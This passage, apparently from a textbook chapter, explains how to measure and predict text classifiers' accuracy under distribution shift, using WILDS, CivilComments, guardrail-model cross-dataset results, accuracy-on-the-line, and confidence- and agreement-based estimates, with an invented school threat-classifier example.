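The first accuracy is in-distribution, because its test examples come from the same source as the training data, and the second is out-of-distribution. The gap between them is 13 percentage points.

Several things could have caused it. The pupils' messages may be harder, so that even a classifier trained on the school's own messages would make more mistakes on them. The school's staff may also follow different labelling rules, such as counting every mention of fire as a threat, so that the right answers have changed while the classifier still does what it learned to do. Or the classifier may have relied on cues that pupils' messages don't contain, which would be a real loss of skill. More training data from the school would help with different labelling rules or missing cues, but not with harder messages.

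### Keeping the test data fixed

To separate a loss of skill from harder examples, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic distribution shifts, recommend comparing two classifiers on the same test data. One of their datasets consists of photographs of wheat fields, in which a model has to find the heads of wheat. A model trained in Europe may do worse in North America because the wheat there looks unfamiliar, or because it grows more densely, which makes the heads harder to pick out for any model. Training a second model in North America and testing both there removes the second possibility:

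gap due to the shift = accuracy when trained on new data − accuracy when trained on old data, both tested on new data

This requires a lot of labelled data from the new setting, which developers usually lack. Koh and colleagues therefore trained the second model, where they could, on a mixture of old and new data, keeping the total amount the same. This model has to fit both settings at once, so the comparison may understate the gap.

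The measured effect of a distribution shift depends on which accuracies are compared. One WILDS task is to name the type of building or land in a satellite image, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. Accuracy in the worst-scoring region of the world was 58.3% on older images and 32.3% on newer ones, a gap of 26 points. When Koh and colleagues mixed some later images into the training data, accuracy on the newer test images rose to 48.6%. By this measure, the shift accounts for about 16 of the 26 points, and the rest may be because the newer images are harder.

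Sometimes distribution shift explains none of a model's lower accuracy on certain groups. Koh and colleagues also studied records of people whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Models predicted much less accurately for some racial groups and locations, even when trained specifically on those groups. The likely cause is noisier data, possibly a result of biased policing.

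Even with a fixed test set, a difference in scores can come from labelling rules as well as skill. A classifier trained on the school's labels also learns the school's rules, so it would beat the vendor's classifier even if both understood the messages equally well. To check for this, the same annotators could relabel a sample from each source under the same instructions.

### Where the new data come from

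Testing a classifier on another existing dataset requires no new labels. The sarcasm classifiers that did little better than chance outside their own dataset were tested this way. But two datasets usually differ in topic, platform, date and annotators, so you can't tell from the drop in performance alone which differences caused it.

Testing on text from a later period is closer to how developers use classifiers, because every classifier works on messages written after its training data. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that scored 0.979 on the 2025 test set of PAN, a yearly text-analysis competition, and 0.891 on the 2026 set. The drop can't be attributed to time alone, because a new edition of the competition can also bring different kinds of text. Testing on past changes also can't show how text will change in the future.

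Developers can test how a classifier will do in an unseen community by keeping whole groups of people out of the training data. WILDS does this with Amazon reviews, where the model predicts the star rating from the text and no reviewer appears in both the training and test data. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but for the reviewer at the 10th percentile it was 53.8%. This gap apparently exists because some people's reviews are harder to classify than others', rather than because the reviewers were new to the model. Koh and colleagues found similar differences between reviewers whether or not the model had seen their reviews in training.

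Subgroup tests need no new source of data. The developer divides the existing test set, for example by dialect or topic, and reports a separate score for each part. This can reveal failures that don't show in the average, but only for groups that somebody thought to define and record in the data.

Minimally edited pairs isolate a single cause of failure. HateCheck's "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants" differ by one word, so a classifier that flags both as hateful has failed to use that word. Such pairs can't measure how often the failure occurs in practice, because they are chosen to test a particular ability.

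Testing only by subgroup or only over time can miss a failure that appears when the two are combined. On satellite images from before 2013, the WILDS model classified 69% of African images correctly, a higher share than for Europe, Asia or the Americas. On images from 2016 onwards, its accuracy was 32% in Africa but stayed above 55% in every other region. A subgroup test on the older images would have missed this failure, and an average over the newer images would have shown a fairly modest drop, from 59.7% to 53.0%.

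### CivilComments and worst-group accuracy

In CivilComments, the WILDS text task that researchers have used most for subgroup tests, a model classifies comments on online articles as toxic or not. At least ten people judged each comment, and the majority decided the label. Koh and colleagues divided about 448,000 comments into 269,038 for training, 45,180 for validation (choosing between versions of a model) and 133,782 for testing. They kept all the comments on an article in the same part so that a model couldn't benefit from having trained on other comments in the same discussion.

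Annotators also recorded whether a comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Splitting each identity's comments into toxic and harmless gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the 16 groups. Without the split by label, a classifier could have the same accuracy on two identities even if it wrongly flagged harmless comments about one and missed toxic comments about the other.

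Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to detect toxic comments. Its average accuracy was 92.2%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 56.0%. The average can be this high because the groups are small. The smallest group, toxic comments that mention other religions, has 520 of the 133,782 test comments, so getting all of them wrong would have lowered average accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

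Part of the 36-point difference is unrelated to identity. The classifier did worse on toxic comments in general because they were a minority in training. When Koh and colleagues trained it on toxic and harmless comments equally often, without using the identities, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2% and average accuracy fell to 89.8%. Their highest worst-group accuracy, 70.0%, came from group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever group the model currently handles worst.

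The next table shows results for a version of group DRO that balanced only toxic against harmless comments. The share of toxic comments is calculated from the group sizes Koh and colleagues report for the test set.

| Identity mentioned | Share of comments that are toxic | Accuracy on harmless comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
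| LGBTQ | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

The more often comments about an identity were toxic, the more often the classifier flagged the harmless ones. It wrongly flagged 28% of the harmless comments that mention Black people and 7% of those that mention Christians. The classifier may have learned to treat the word "Black" as a sign of toxicity. But harmless comments in a heated argument about race may also be closer to the borderline than harmless comments about church. Koh and colleagues had too few examples to test this by training a separate model for each identity. Comments that mention Black people made up less than 4% of the training data.

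Worst-group accuracy has other limits. It is the lowest of 16 group accuracies, each based on far fewer comments than the overall average, so chance affects it more. Across five training runs of the ordinary classifier, the standard deviation was 3.6 points for worst-group accuracy and 0.1 for average accuracy. The measure also weights missed abuse and false alarms equally. The groups depend on whom a comment mentions, not on who wrote it, so a classifier could have high worst-group accuracy and still flag comments in African American English too often.

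Researchers still use the CivilComments task. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) found that ordinary training had the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy of the methods it compared. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) reports that the gap between average and worst-group scores was a third to almost a half smaller for newer models behind Google's toxicity scorer than for DistilBERT. However, it describes the worst score as the lowest of eight subpopulations rather than 16 groups, so the figures may not be comparable. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still uses the original test split and all 16 groups, and the WILDS website describes the benchmark as actively maintained. But most of the comments come from a single year before 2020, so CivilComments is better suited to comparing training methods than to predicting how a classifier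 will handle current slang.

### Text benchmarks after WILDS

Only two of the ten WILDS datasets consist of ordinary written language. BOSS, which Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, consists entirely of text. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), it covers five tasks, including toxicity detection and sentiment analysis. Each task has one large dataset for the in-distribution score and three others for the out-of-distribution scores. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GLUE-X, also from 2023, has 8 datasets for training and 16 for evaluation.

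Using three new datasets per task reduces the influence of any one odd dataset on the conclusion. But the test examples still change along with their source, so the comparison can't separate harder data from a loss of skill. Some of the data are also difficult by design. *Robustness in Large Language Models* lists DynaSent, a sentiment dataset whose creators looked for sentences that models trained on standard data would get wrong, which partly explains low scores on it. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) likewise warns of a gap between robustness to adversarial examples and realistic tests on new data.

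### Dividing a drop into its causes

Developers need to know why a model's accuracy fell to decide what to fix. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides the drop into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to changed labels for the same inputs. For example, a model trained in West Virginia to predict from demographic data whether a person has a job was correct for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. The drop could come from changed inputs, if Maryland has more of the kinds of people who are hard to predict anywhere, or from changed labels, if people with the same demographics have different chances of having a job in the two states.

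The difficulty is that labels for the same inputs can only be compared where both places have those inputs. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared mix S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both the training data P and the new data Q. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of an input x in each, its weight in S is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). Let E(mix, labels) be the classifier's error rate when the inputs come from one source and the relation between inputs and labels from another. The increase in error is then a sum of three differences:

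E(Q, Q) − E(P, P) = [E(S, P) − E(P, P)] + [E(S, Q) − E(S, P)] + [E(Q, Q) − E(S, Q)]

The middle bracket holds the inputs fixed and changes only the labels. The outer two hold the labels fixed and change only the inputs.

Here is an invented example for the school, with three kinds of message:

| Kind of message | Share in vendor's test (P) | Share in school (Q) | Share in shared mix (S) | Error rate in vendor's test | Error rate in school |
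|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 80% | 40% | 67% | 2% | 2% |
| Violent wording | 20% | 40% | 33% | 20% | 35% |
| New slang | 0% | 20% | 0% | none to test | 30% |

The vendor's test gives an error rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%. In the school it is 0.4 × 2% + 0.4 × 35% + 0.2 × 30% = 20.8%. On the shared mix, the error rate is 8.0% with the vendor's labels and 13.0% with the school's. The increase of 15.2 points therefore divides as follows:

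- 8.0 − 5.6 = 2.4 points arise because violent wording, which was already difficult, is more common in the shared mix than in the vendor's test.
- 13.0 − 8.0 = 5.0 points arise because the same kinds of message get different labels in the school.
- 20.8 − 13.0 = 7.8 points arise because the school has messages that were rare or absent in the vendor's data, mainly the slang.

Each part may need a different remedy. For the 2.4 points, the vendor could give violent wording more weight in training. For the 5.0 points, it needs new labels from the school or extra information in the input, such as the preceding messages. For the 7.8 points, it needs examples of the slang. Cai and colleagues caution that the line between the two parts due to changed inputs is somewhat arbitrary, so their sum, 10.2 points, is more meaningful than either figure alone.

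The method needs some labelled examples from the new setting, though fewer than training a new classifier would take. A second classifier estimates the shared mix by predicting whether each example comes from the old data or the new. Examples that it can't assign confidently to either count as shared.

Cai and colleagues tested this method on employment records and satellite images. It is harder to apply to text, because two messages are seldom identical and somebody has to decide which ones count as the same input. If the comparison uses only broad features such as "violent wording", it may miss differences in how pupils and adults phrase their threats, and the method will count them as a change in labels. It also can't distinguish new labelling rules from missing context.

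### Two results from safety classifiers in 2026

Condrey entered a PAN task in which a classifier receives a question to a chatbot and the chatbot's written reasoning, then labels the reasoning safe or unsafe. Entries were scored by macro F1, the average of the F-scores for the two labels. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, scored 0.834 on validation examples drawn from the training data and 0.448 on the official test. Flipping a coin would score about 0.5 if both labels were equally common.

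The test differed greatly from the training data. Training examples averaged 40 to 56 reasoning steps and were all in one language, while test examples had about five steps and were in more than 15 languages. The difficulty of the test examples can't explain the whole drop, because the winning team scored 0.75 on the same test. Condrey's final entry, which combined several judgements by large language models, scored 0.66.

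| Condrey's method | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 28 measured features of the text | 0.502 | 0.362 |
| Rule that looks for refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Word frequencies | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.834 | 0.448 |

Validation scores greatly overstated how well every method would do on the test, but they didn't reverse the methods' order. The two methods with high validation scores did better on the test than the two with low ones. Condrey concludes that the validation scores were actively misleading, and writes that the method with the best validation score, XLM-RoBERTa, had the worst test score. In the table, two methods have lower test scores than XLM-RoBERTa.

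A related task in the same competition, distinguishing human-written from AI-written solutions to problems, shows how such a drop can happen. All the training examples were about mathematics, while 84% of the test examples were about other subjects. The phrase "Final Answer:" appeared in 93.6% of the training examples and in none of the test examples. A classifier that used markers like this scored 0.97 in validation and 0.69 on the test. After Condrey removed the markers and added measures of vocabulary, the validation score fell to 0.886 and the test score stayed at 0.69, so the markers had improved only the validation score. Condrey gives the same explanation for the safety classifier, but doesn't report which cues XLM-RoBERTa used.

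Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. Their guardrail model, ARBITER, writes one argument that a prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe before classifying the prompt. They trained a version on each of three public datasets and tested every version on all three. The table shows F-scores for unsafe prompts, multiplied by 100. The last row shows GuardReasoner, an older guardrail model trained on data from all three sources.

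| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.2 | 84.2 | 71.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.9 | 89.1 | 68.0 |
| ToxicChat | 78.9 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| All three (GuardReasoner, 8 billion parameters) | 83.1 | 89.0 | 74.8 |

The version trained on AEGIS2.0 scored 15.4 points lower on ToxicChat than on its own test set. On the same ToxicChat test data, it scored 10.5 points lower than the version trained on ToxicChat, which reached 82.3. The other 4.9 points of the drop are because ToxicChat is harder or has fewer unsafe prompts, which lowers F-scores.

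In the other direction, the usual comparison understates the loss because AEGIS2.0 is an easier test than ToxicChat. The version trained on ToxicChat scored only 3.4 points lower on AEGIS2.0 than on ToxicChat, but its AEGIS2.0 score was 8.4 points below that of the version trained on AEGIS2.0.

Even on a fixed test, these gaps partly reflect differences in labelling rules, because each version also learned its own dataset's definition of unsafe. The size of the gap also depends on which models are compared. On ToxicChat, the version trained on AEGIS2.0 was only 3.0 points behind GuardReasoner, whose training data included ToxicChat. This comparison is rougher because the two models differ in more than their training data.

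Islam and colleagues report that ARBITER scored highest in five of the six settings where they could compare models trained on the same dataset and tested on a different one. But its reasoning didn't always help. In one run trained on WildGuardMix, a version trained to answer without reasoning scored 71.9 on ToxicChat, compared with 68.8 for the full method.

### When the "new" data aren't new, or aren't typical

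Language models are trained on text from the web, which may include published test sets. This is called contamination, and it can distort the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores in either direction. If the training text included the supposedly new examples, the out-of-distribution score is too high and the gap looks too small. If it included the old test set, the in-distribution score is too high, and part of the drop on new data occurs only because the model can't rely on memorised answers there. ToxicChat has been public since 2023, so the Llama model on which Islam and colleagues built ARBITER could have been trained on some of it before they trained any version of ARBITER.

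Developers can also inflate a test score without copying any of the test examples. If a vendor tries 50 versions of a classifier on the school's messages and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be partly luck. WILDS therefore supplies a separate validation set for most tasks, with a shift similar but not identical to the one in the final test.

Koh and colleagues selected datasets for WILDS on which the shift caused a large drop in performance. They also examined other shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews, such as new product categories and later years, but left them out because many caused only modest drops. This selection suits a benchmark meant to improve training methods, but it makes the gaps in WILDS larger than a developer should expect from an average shift. A vendor has an incentive to show a small drop, and could do so by choosing new data that closely resemble the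 old.

The school could avoid this problem by drawing a random sample of its own recent messages and asking staff who know the pupils to label them. A thousand messages would give a reasonable estimate of the false positive rate. But if only one message in many thousands is a real threat, the sample will probably contain none, in which case the school can't use it to estimate recall.

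## Does a better benchmark score mean better performance on new data?

Suppose the school is choosing between two threat classifiers. On the same public benchmark, one is right about 95% of the messages and the other about 90%. The school could take these figures to mean three different things:

- *Same error rate:* the better classifier will also be wrong about 5% of the pupils' messages.
- *Same ranking:* whatever the new error rates are, the 95% classifier will make fewer mistakes at the school than the 90% one.
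- *Predictable error rate:* the error rates will change, but the school can calculate the new ones from the old ones.

Accuracy often drops on new data, so the school can't count on the same error rate. The other two claims have much more evidence, although most of it comes from images.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 models, from large neural networks to simple methods that copy the label of the most similar training example. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first and tested them on both. They then plotted each model's accuracy on the first dataset against its accuracy on the second. For many pairs, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

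One pair was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to reproduce it using the same procedure. A line through the points for 1,060 models had an R² of 0.995, where 1 would mean every point lies on the line. For satellite images taken years after the training images, R² was 0.984. Giving a model more training data or training it longer usually moved it along the line.

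The line is straight only on a stretched scale. An improvement from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while one from 60% to 61% hardly changes them, so equal steps in accuracy aren't equally meaningful. Miller and colleagues therefore used the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. On this scale, the line has the equation

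Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a slope of a = 0.842 and an intercept of b = −0.216 for CIFAR-10.1. For a model with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, and 0.842 × 1.28 − 0.216 is 0.86, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 81% on CIFAR-10.1. The table shows the same calculation for two other accuracies and for CIFAR-10.2, another reproduction, where a is 0.768 and b is −0.287.

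| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Expected on CIFAR-10.1 | Expected on CIFAR-10.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | 84% |
| 90% | 81% | 76% |
| 80% | 69% | 64% |

All three models get worse, but their ranking stays the same. Someone who chose the 95% model would have chosen correctly, but would see more than twice as many mistakes as expected.

Predicting the new accuracy requires knowing a and b, which differ between the two columns even though both new datasets imitate the same original. Miller and colleagues needed labels for the new data to find the line. If the school had such labels, it could measure both classifiers' accuracy directly.

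Baek and colleagues mention Mania and Sra's possible explanation for the line. It assumes that a more accurate model rarely gets an example wrong that a less accurate one gets right. A new mix of the same kinds of examples can then raise both models' error rates, but it can hardly reverse their order. The explanation also requires the right label for each example to stay the same.

### Text classifiers

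Miller and colleagues tested only image tasks, but they cite work that found similar trends in language tasks. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) accepts that language models that score better on familiar data also tend to do better on unfamiliar data, and removes this effect statistically before comparing new test sets. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that a language model's loss (its error in predicting text) on familiar data predicted its loss on computer code better than measures of its internal geometry did.

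Models can also keep the same ranking on new data when all of them are useless there. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tested fake-news classifiers that were nearly perfect on ISOT, the collection of articles they were trained on. On another collection, LIAR, two simple linear models had ROC AUCs of 0.54 and 0.56, and DistilBERT had 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. DistilBERT was still the best of the three, but all of them were less accurate than a program that always answered "real".

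The same study also tested classifiers on new topics within ISOT, and this time the ranking changed. DistilBERT had beaten the linear model on every measure in-distribution, but on the new topics it did worse on every measure that corrects for how common fake news is. The validation F-score was highest where test performance was worst, so it would have misled a developer who relied on it.

Among Condrey's safety classifiers, XLM-RoBERTa scored slightly higher than the word-frequency method on the validation data, but not on the test data. It clearly beat two other methods in validation and stayed ahead of them on the test. A large benchmark lead is therefore probably better evidence than a small one that a classifier will do better on new data.

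The choice of measure can also hide part of a drop in performance. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that a detector's losses on unfamiliar text looked much less severe when measured by ROC AUC than at a fixed threshold. ROC AUC only measures how well the detector ranks AI text above human text, but a university that accuses students whose work scores above a certain threshold needs to know how many human texts also score above it.

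### Shortcuts that reverse

Miller and colleagues found that Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset for detecting tumours in tissue samples, is a clear exception to the line. The new test samples come from a hospital that wasn't in the training data and that stains and scans its tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on the new one.

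In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at Camelyon17. They retrained the last layer of each of ten existing neural networks many times, varying the random starting point and the length of training. They also trained sets of models with a penalty for relying on the same features, so that the models would differ more. Among models built on the same network, accuracy at the new hospital rose with accuracy at the familiar ones up to a point, after which models that did better at the familiar hospitals did worse at the new one.

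A classifier can score higher on a benchmark but do worse on new data when it relies on a feature that is misleading in the new data. Suppose that in the vendor's training data, messages with a skull emoji are usually threats, while the school's pupils use the emoji to mean "I'm dying of laughter". The more weight a classifier puts on the emoji, the better it does on the vendor's test and the worse it does at the school.

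Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets, meaning that models with higher scores on familiar data did worse on new data. They also point to the same pattern on three benchmarks from another group's work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The test data in these benchmarks were very different from the training data. In that group's question-answering experiments, the difference was smaller, and models with higher scores on familiar data also did better on new data, as is usual.

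Earlier studies may have missed such cases because they compared too narrow a range of models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for a fixed time and put all ten networks on one plot, the inverse pattern disappeared. Their result still doesn't make a low benchmark score a good sign, because the inverse pattern on Camelyon17 covers a fairly narrow range of accuracies near the top, and some of the models came from a method designed to make them unusual.

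A benchmark may also have no shortcut that points to the right label in some settings and the wrong one in others. Researchers built a shortcut into ColoredMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by tying each digit's colour to its label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version with three settings. Colour points to the right label in two and usually to the wrong one in the third. The tested methods were accurate in the first two settings and poor in the third. Adding another setting where colour pointed to the right label didn't help with the third, but adding a second setting where it usually pointed to the wrong one largely did.

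If the benchmark had included only the first two settings, models would have scored better by relying on colour. When models' scores on two test sets fall close to a line, this may therefore mean only that the same shortcuts work on both. The pattern is good evidence of how a model would perform under similar shifts, but weak evidence that it would perform well under a reversal.

### Noisy labels

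*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data can also make the relation between old and new accuracy negative. Suppose an annotator has mistakenly labelled "See you at lunch, Priya" as a threat. A large model trained until it fits every label has to use some detail that distinguishes this message from others, perhaps the name. This rarely affects its accuracy on the old test data. But a model that has memorised thousands of such mistakes relies on as many irrelevant details, and many of them change at once in a new setting.

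For a simple linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove that the chance of misclassifying a new example is at least 1 − e^−Γ, where Γ grows with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses and with the smallest weight it puts on any of them. They assume that the shift in the data tends to push the classifier's score towards the wrong side of the decision boundary, and that the score was not far from that boundary before the shift.

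They tested the idea on a version of the WILDS satellite images in which the type of building or land was artificially tied to the region. In one condition they also corrupted the labels, with a probability of one half. Among more than 400 models, three patterns appeared:

- Models that fitted clean labels perfectly did better on new data when they did better on old data.
- Models that fitted the noisy labels perfectly did worse on new data when they did better on old data.
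- Models that trained on the noisy labels but didn't fit them perfectly, for example because training stopped early, showed a weaker positive relation.

In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on the old data but lowered it on the new data, because at the same rate of noise a larger set contains more wrong labels for the model to memorise.

That much label noise is extreme, but text datasets can be very noisy too, as the sarcasm hashtags suggest. It is less clear whether noise does the same damage to text classifiers, because developers often fine-tune language models for only a few passes through the data, which may be too few for the models to memorise every wrong label.

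### A change in the right label

A ranking can also reverse when only the rule for what counts as a threat changes. Suppose classifiers A and B get the same 40 of 1,000 school messages wrong and disagree on another 40, which are jokes about burning the building down. A lets the jokes pass and B flags them. In September, when the school treats such jokes as harmless, A makes 40 mistakes and B makes 80. In October, the school starts counting them as threats, and the two totals swap.

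In Mania and Sra's terms, B got wrong every message that A got wrong in September, so B could not have scored higher than A on any new mix of the same messages. The new rule reversed their order by changing P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the message. The order would also reverse without a new rule if pupils who used to joke about fires began to mean it.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

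A school usually has plenty of its own messages but no labels for them. Researchers have proposed several methods for estimating a classifier's accuracy from such data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses the classifier's confidence in each answer. In the simplest version, a threat score of 0.83 means a confidence of 0.83 that the message is a threat, and a score of 0.10 means a confidence of 0.90 that it is harmless.

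With invented numbers, the method works as follows:

1. The vendor runs the classifier on 1,000 labelled test messages and finds 70 mistakes, an error rate of 7%.
2. It sorts the messages by confidence and finds the cut-off that has exactly 70 messages below it, say 0.71.
3. The school runs the classifier on 1,000 of its own messages, without labels. If 200 of them have a confidence below 0.71, the estimated error rate is 20%.

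Some of the 200 uncertain answers may be right, and some of the confident ones may be wrong. In the vendor's data, these two groups were the same size, so the number of uncertain answers equalled the number of wrong answers. ATC's estimate for the school is accurate only if the same is true there.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC with DistilBERT on two WILDS text datasets. Its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.6 percentage points for Amazon reviews and 7.1 points for toxic comments in CivilComments. Averaging the classifier's confidence gave estimates that were off by 2.4 and 11.0 points, even after the researchers had calibrated the classifier on the old data. An error of 7 points would matter a great deal to the school, since it is as large as the classifier's error rate on the vendor's test.

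ATC did worst on new kinds of examples. On images of subgroups missing from the training data, such as new types of animal within a known category, the version that usually performed best was off by 7 to 18 points.

The method also works only if confidence varies with accuracy. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, 99.4% of a detector's answers about text from unfamiliar domains had a score of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. Any cut-off would have to separate reliable from unreliable answers almost entirely within those two narrow ranges.

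### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Baek and colleagues use a different clue, which is how often two classifiers give the same answer. Counting this requires no labels. They found that when models' accuracies lie on a line, the agreement between pairs of models usually lies on nearly the same line. This leads to a simple method:

1. Take several neural networks trained for the same task. For each pair, measure how often they agree on the old test data and on the new, unlabelled data.
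2. Plot each pair as a point on the probit scale and fit a line through the points, which gives estimates of a and b.
3. If the points lie close to the line, put each network's known accuracy on the old data into the equation to estimate its accuracy on the new data.

For CIFAR-10.1, the line fitted to agreement has a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. It predicts 81% accuracy on the new data for a model that is 90% accurate on CIFAR-10, and the line fitted to accuracy gives the same rounded figure. For CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line predicts 80%, which is about 4 points too high.

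A refined version also uses how often each model agrees with the others on the new data. Its estimates were off by 1.1 points on average for CIFAR-10.1, 1.3 for the satellite images and 5.5 for Camelyon17. A user could have anticipated the larger error on Camelyon17 because the agreement points were widely scattered, with an R² of only 0.23. Users of ATC get no such warning, and it was off by 11.9 points on Camelyon17.

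A developer with only one classifier can save copies of it at different stages of training and compare those. In two image tests, the estimates were off by 2.2 and 3.6 points. But the two lines match only for neural networks, and nobody has fully explained why they match. Baek and colleagues tested the method mostly on images.

Classifiers can also agree because they all make the same mistake. For example, five classifiers could all misread "You did not disappoint!" in the Edinburgh tweet as praise.

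Similarity between the old and new data predicts performance on the new data less precisely. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) measured similarity by training a simple classifier to tell apart the writing of two language models. The more mistakes the classifier made, the better a detector of AI-written text trained on one model tended to work on the other. The correlation was 0.755, so similarity accounts for about 57% of the variation in the detectors' performance. For example, text from Gemini 3 Pro Preview overlapped with text from Qwen and Llama 3.3, and detectors transferred better between these models.

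### What unlabelled data cannot show

Each of these methods assumes something about how the data have changed, and Garg and colleagues prove that some such assumption is necessary. Even with complete knowledge of the old data, including the labels, and unlimited unlabelled examples of the new data, nobody could work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy unless assumptions about the shift determined a single possible P(Y|X).

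An invented example shows why. Suppose a classifier flags every message with violent wording and passes the rest. In the vendor's test of 500 threats and 500 harmless messages, 400 of the threats and 50 of the harmless messages have violent wording, so the error rate is 15%. The school then finds violent wording in 170 of 1,000 unlabelled messages. At least three explanations fit:

| What has changed | Real threats | Wrong decisions | Precision |
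|---|---|---|---|
| Threats are rarer, but people word threats and harmless messages as before (label shift) | 100 | 110 | 47% |
| Violent wording is rarer, but it means what it did before (covariate shift) | 302 | 170 | 89% |
| Violent wording has become a running joke (concept shift) | 5 | 165 | 3% |

In the first row, 80 of the 100 threats and 90 of the 900 harmless messages have violent wording, which gives the observed total of 170. In the second row, as in the vendor's test, 8 in 9 messages with violent wording are threats, and 2 in 11 of the others are threats. In the last row, only five of the messages with violent wording are threats, and all the others are harmless.

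In all three cases, the school would see the same messages, scores and confidence, and any two classifiers would agree equally often. A method that uses only this information must therefore give the same estimate each time, so it can be right in at most one case. If the school had good reason to assume label shift, it could calculate the 11% error rate, but the unlabelled messages alone can't confirm that assumption.

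Pragmatic ambiguity means the last row could happen in practice. As with the Monday message, the classifier gives the same words the same score, but the share of them that are serious threats can change with the mix of contexts.

Unlabelled data can still help detect a change in context if the change also affects the text. For example, a conflict might also produce more insults, and a school that noticed this would have a reason to check the classifier. But the number of insults wouldn't show how many of the pupils who had joked about fires were no longer joking.

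### What a small labelled sample adds

Labels from the new setting can distinguish explanations that unlabelled data can't. Suppose staff who know the pupils in the example above check a random 50 of the 170 flagged messages. They should find about 24 real threats under label shift, 44 under covariate shift, and one or two if violent wording has become a running joke. Chance would change these counts a little, but not enough to make the three explanations hard to tell apart.

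Staff can also find out which of two classifiers is more accurate by labelling only a few messages. If both classifiers give a yes-or-no answer to the same 1,000 messages, they are both right or both wrong wherever they agree, so only the messages on which they disagree affect the ranking. If they disagree on 60, and staff side with classifier A on 40 and with B on 20, A made 20 fewer mistakes on the 1,000 messages. Staff can then tell from the labels whether A's advantage came from fewer false alarms or fewer missed threats.

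This comparison doesn't show how many mistakes either classifier makes, because both may be wrong about many of the other 940 messages. To estimate that number, the school needs a random sample of all its messages. If a classifier is right about 160 of 200, its accuracy on the school's messages is probably between about 74% and 85%. An ATC estimate of 93% would then be clearly too high, and the staff could read the 40 mistakes to find out why. A sample of 200 is too small to measure how often the classifier misses very rare threats.

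Garg and colleagues say the straightforward way to check a classifier is to collect new labels, but they consider this prohibitively expensive, especially when the data keep changing. That is true for a company that has to check hundreds of settings, but a school could label 50 flagged messages in an afternoon and repeat this when the jokes change.

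## Does a classifier know when it is likely to be wrong?

The staff at a school can't read every message, so they have to choose which of the classifier's decisions to check. They can check only the low-confidence decisions if those include most of its mistakes. But a classifier can also be wrong with high confidence, and a change in the data can make this much more common.

### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

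Suppose staff label 1,000 messages and group the classifier's answers by confidence, so that threat scores of 0.95 and 0.05 both count as 95% confidence. The numbers are invented.

| Confidence | Messages | Average confidence | Share of answers that are right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 90–100% | 700 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

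The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of messages in each group:

ECE = Σ (messages in group / all messages) × |accuracy − average confidence|

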